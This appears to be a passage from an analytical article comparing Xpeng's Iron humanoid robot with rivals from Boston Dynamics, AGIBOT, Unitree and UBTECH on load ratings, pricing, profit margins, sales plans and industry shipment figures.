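Load figures can vary just as much within one robot. Boston Dynamics rates Atlas at 50 kg for a brief lift, 30 kg for sustained work and 20 kg for one hand. If it had published only the 50 kg figure, Atlas would appear ten times as strong as one arm of AGIBOT's A3 Ultra, which is rated at 5 kg. Atlas's one-handed figure is a fairer comparison and is four times as high, though AGIBOT may have measured its figure with the arm stretched out, where lifting is hardest.

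Battery life figures are also hard to compare. Boston Dynamics is unusual in publishing separate times for ordinary work and heavy lifting, and the time for heavy lifting is half as long. Iron would be much easier to compare if Xpeng published separate times for standing, walking and carrying.

### What Iron costs

He Xiaopeng said in early December that Iron would cost more than 300,000 yuan, or about 45,000 US dollars. A week earlier, Gu had suggested a price near that of the median electric car. Xpeng's own cars cost from 119,800 to 309,800 yuan, according to IT之家's *小鹏IRON人形机器人明年上市，售价或与电动汽车相当* (2026), so He's figure would put Iron near or above the top of that range.

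Other humanoids cost anything from a tenth of that to more than three times as much:

- **Unitree R1:** 29,900 yuan, down from 39,900, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). This small robot dates from 2025.
- **UBTECH U1:** 119,800 yuan for the Lite, 169,800 for the Pro, and 880,000 or 990,000 for the female and male Ultra.
- **Unitree H2:** 29,900 US dollars, about 200,000 yuan, according to KrASIA's *Unitree’s new H2 brings “streamlined elegance” to humanoid robotics*. On its own page, Unitree asks buyers to contact its sales staff.

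The H2 looks at least 100,000 yuan cheaper than Iron, but a buyer who wants it to handle objects has to add hands. Iron's price may also leave out some costs, because Xpeng plans to charge for software and tokens by subscription. A price of 300,000 yuan, spread over three years of eight-hour days, comes to about 34 yuan an hour, excluding subscriptions, repairs and any help from staff.

He Xiaopeng expects a profit margin of about 50%, almost four times that of the car business. Xpeng's gross margin on cars was 13.1% in the third quarter, so he probably means a gross margin, which leaves out research spending. At that margin, a robot sold for 300,000 yuan would cost Xpeng 150,000 yuan to make and bring in 150,000 yuan of gross profit. Xpeng spent nearly 3 billion yuan on robotics in 2026, according to 智东西. It would have to sell about 20,000 Irons at that price to recover that year's spending.

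The margin is also hard to reconcile with his earlier cost estimates. 凤凰网's *小鹏人形机器人定价将超30万元* (2026) reports that he expected the robot's hardware to cost about as much as a car's at first, and software to make up as much as half of the robot's total cost, compared with 10% for a car. At Xpeng's average margin, the hardware of a 200,000-yuan car would cost about 156,000 yuan, which is more than the 150,000 yuan available for Iron's hardware and software together. Either Xpeng has cut the cost of the hardware since then, or the final price will be well above 300,000 yuan.

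Gu says Xpeng plans to sell tens of thousands of Irons in 2027, IT之家 reports. 孙 reports that sales outside the company will start only in the second half of the year, which would leave Xpeng about six months to reach that number. He Xiaopeng has estimated that the world market for advanced robots may be only tens of thousands, according to Modern Robotics. The sales plan therefore depends on the market growing very quickly or on Iron taking much of it from rivals.

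### Robots already at work

Counterpoint Research estimates that makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. AGIBOT remained the largest maker, although its share fell from 43% in the first half of the year to 28.8%. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. On these figures, Xpeng's decision to start with service work puts it where most of the growth occurred, although 凤凰网 presents that decision as the reverse of what most makers do.

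The number of robots shipped can exceed the number doing jobs. In April AGIBOT said it had produced its 10,000th robot in March, but in the same release it counted only "hundreds" deployed across its projects. The rest may include robots in laboratories, rental fleets and data collection, as well as models that are not humanoid. HumanoidMegaHub reports that AGIBOT's robots have also started work at the Tokyo headquarters of the property company Mitsubishi Estate, which is close to the kind of job Xpeng wants for Iron.

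Orders are even weaker evidence. UBTECH announced more than 10,000 orders for the U1 on launch day, but customers could reserve a robot with a deposit of 3,000 yuan. Hyundai, the first customer for Atlas, was due to receive a fleet in 2026 at a centre where it prepares robots for factory work.

If Xpeng keeps to its schedule, AGIBOT will have been selling the A3 for more than a year before outside businesses can buy an Iron. In that time, AGIBOT can learn which faults appear after months of use by customers, while Xpeng will be able to learn only from the robots in its own showrooms.
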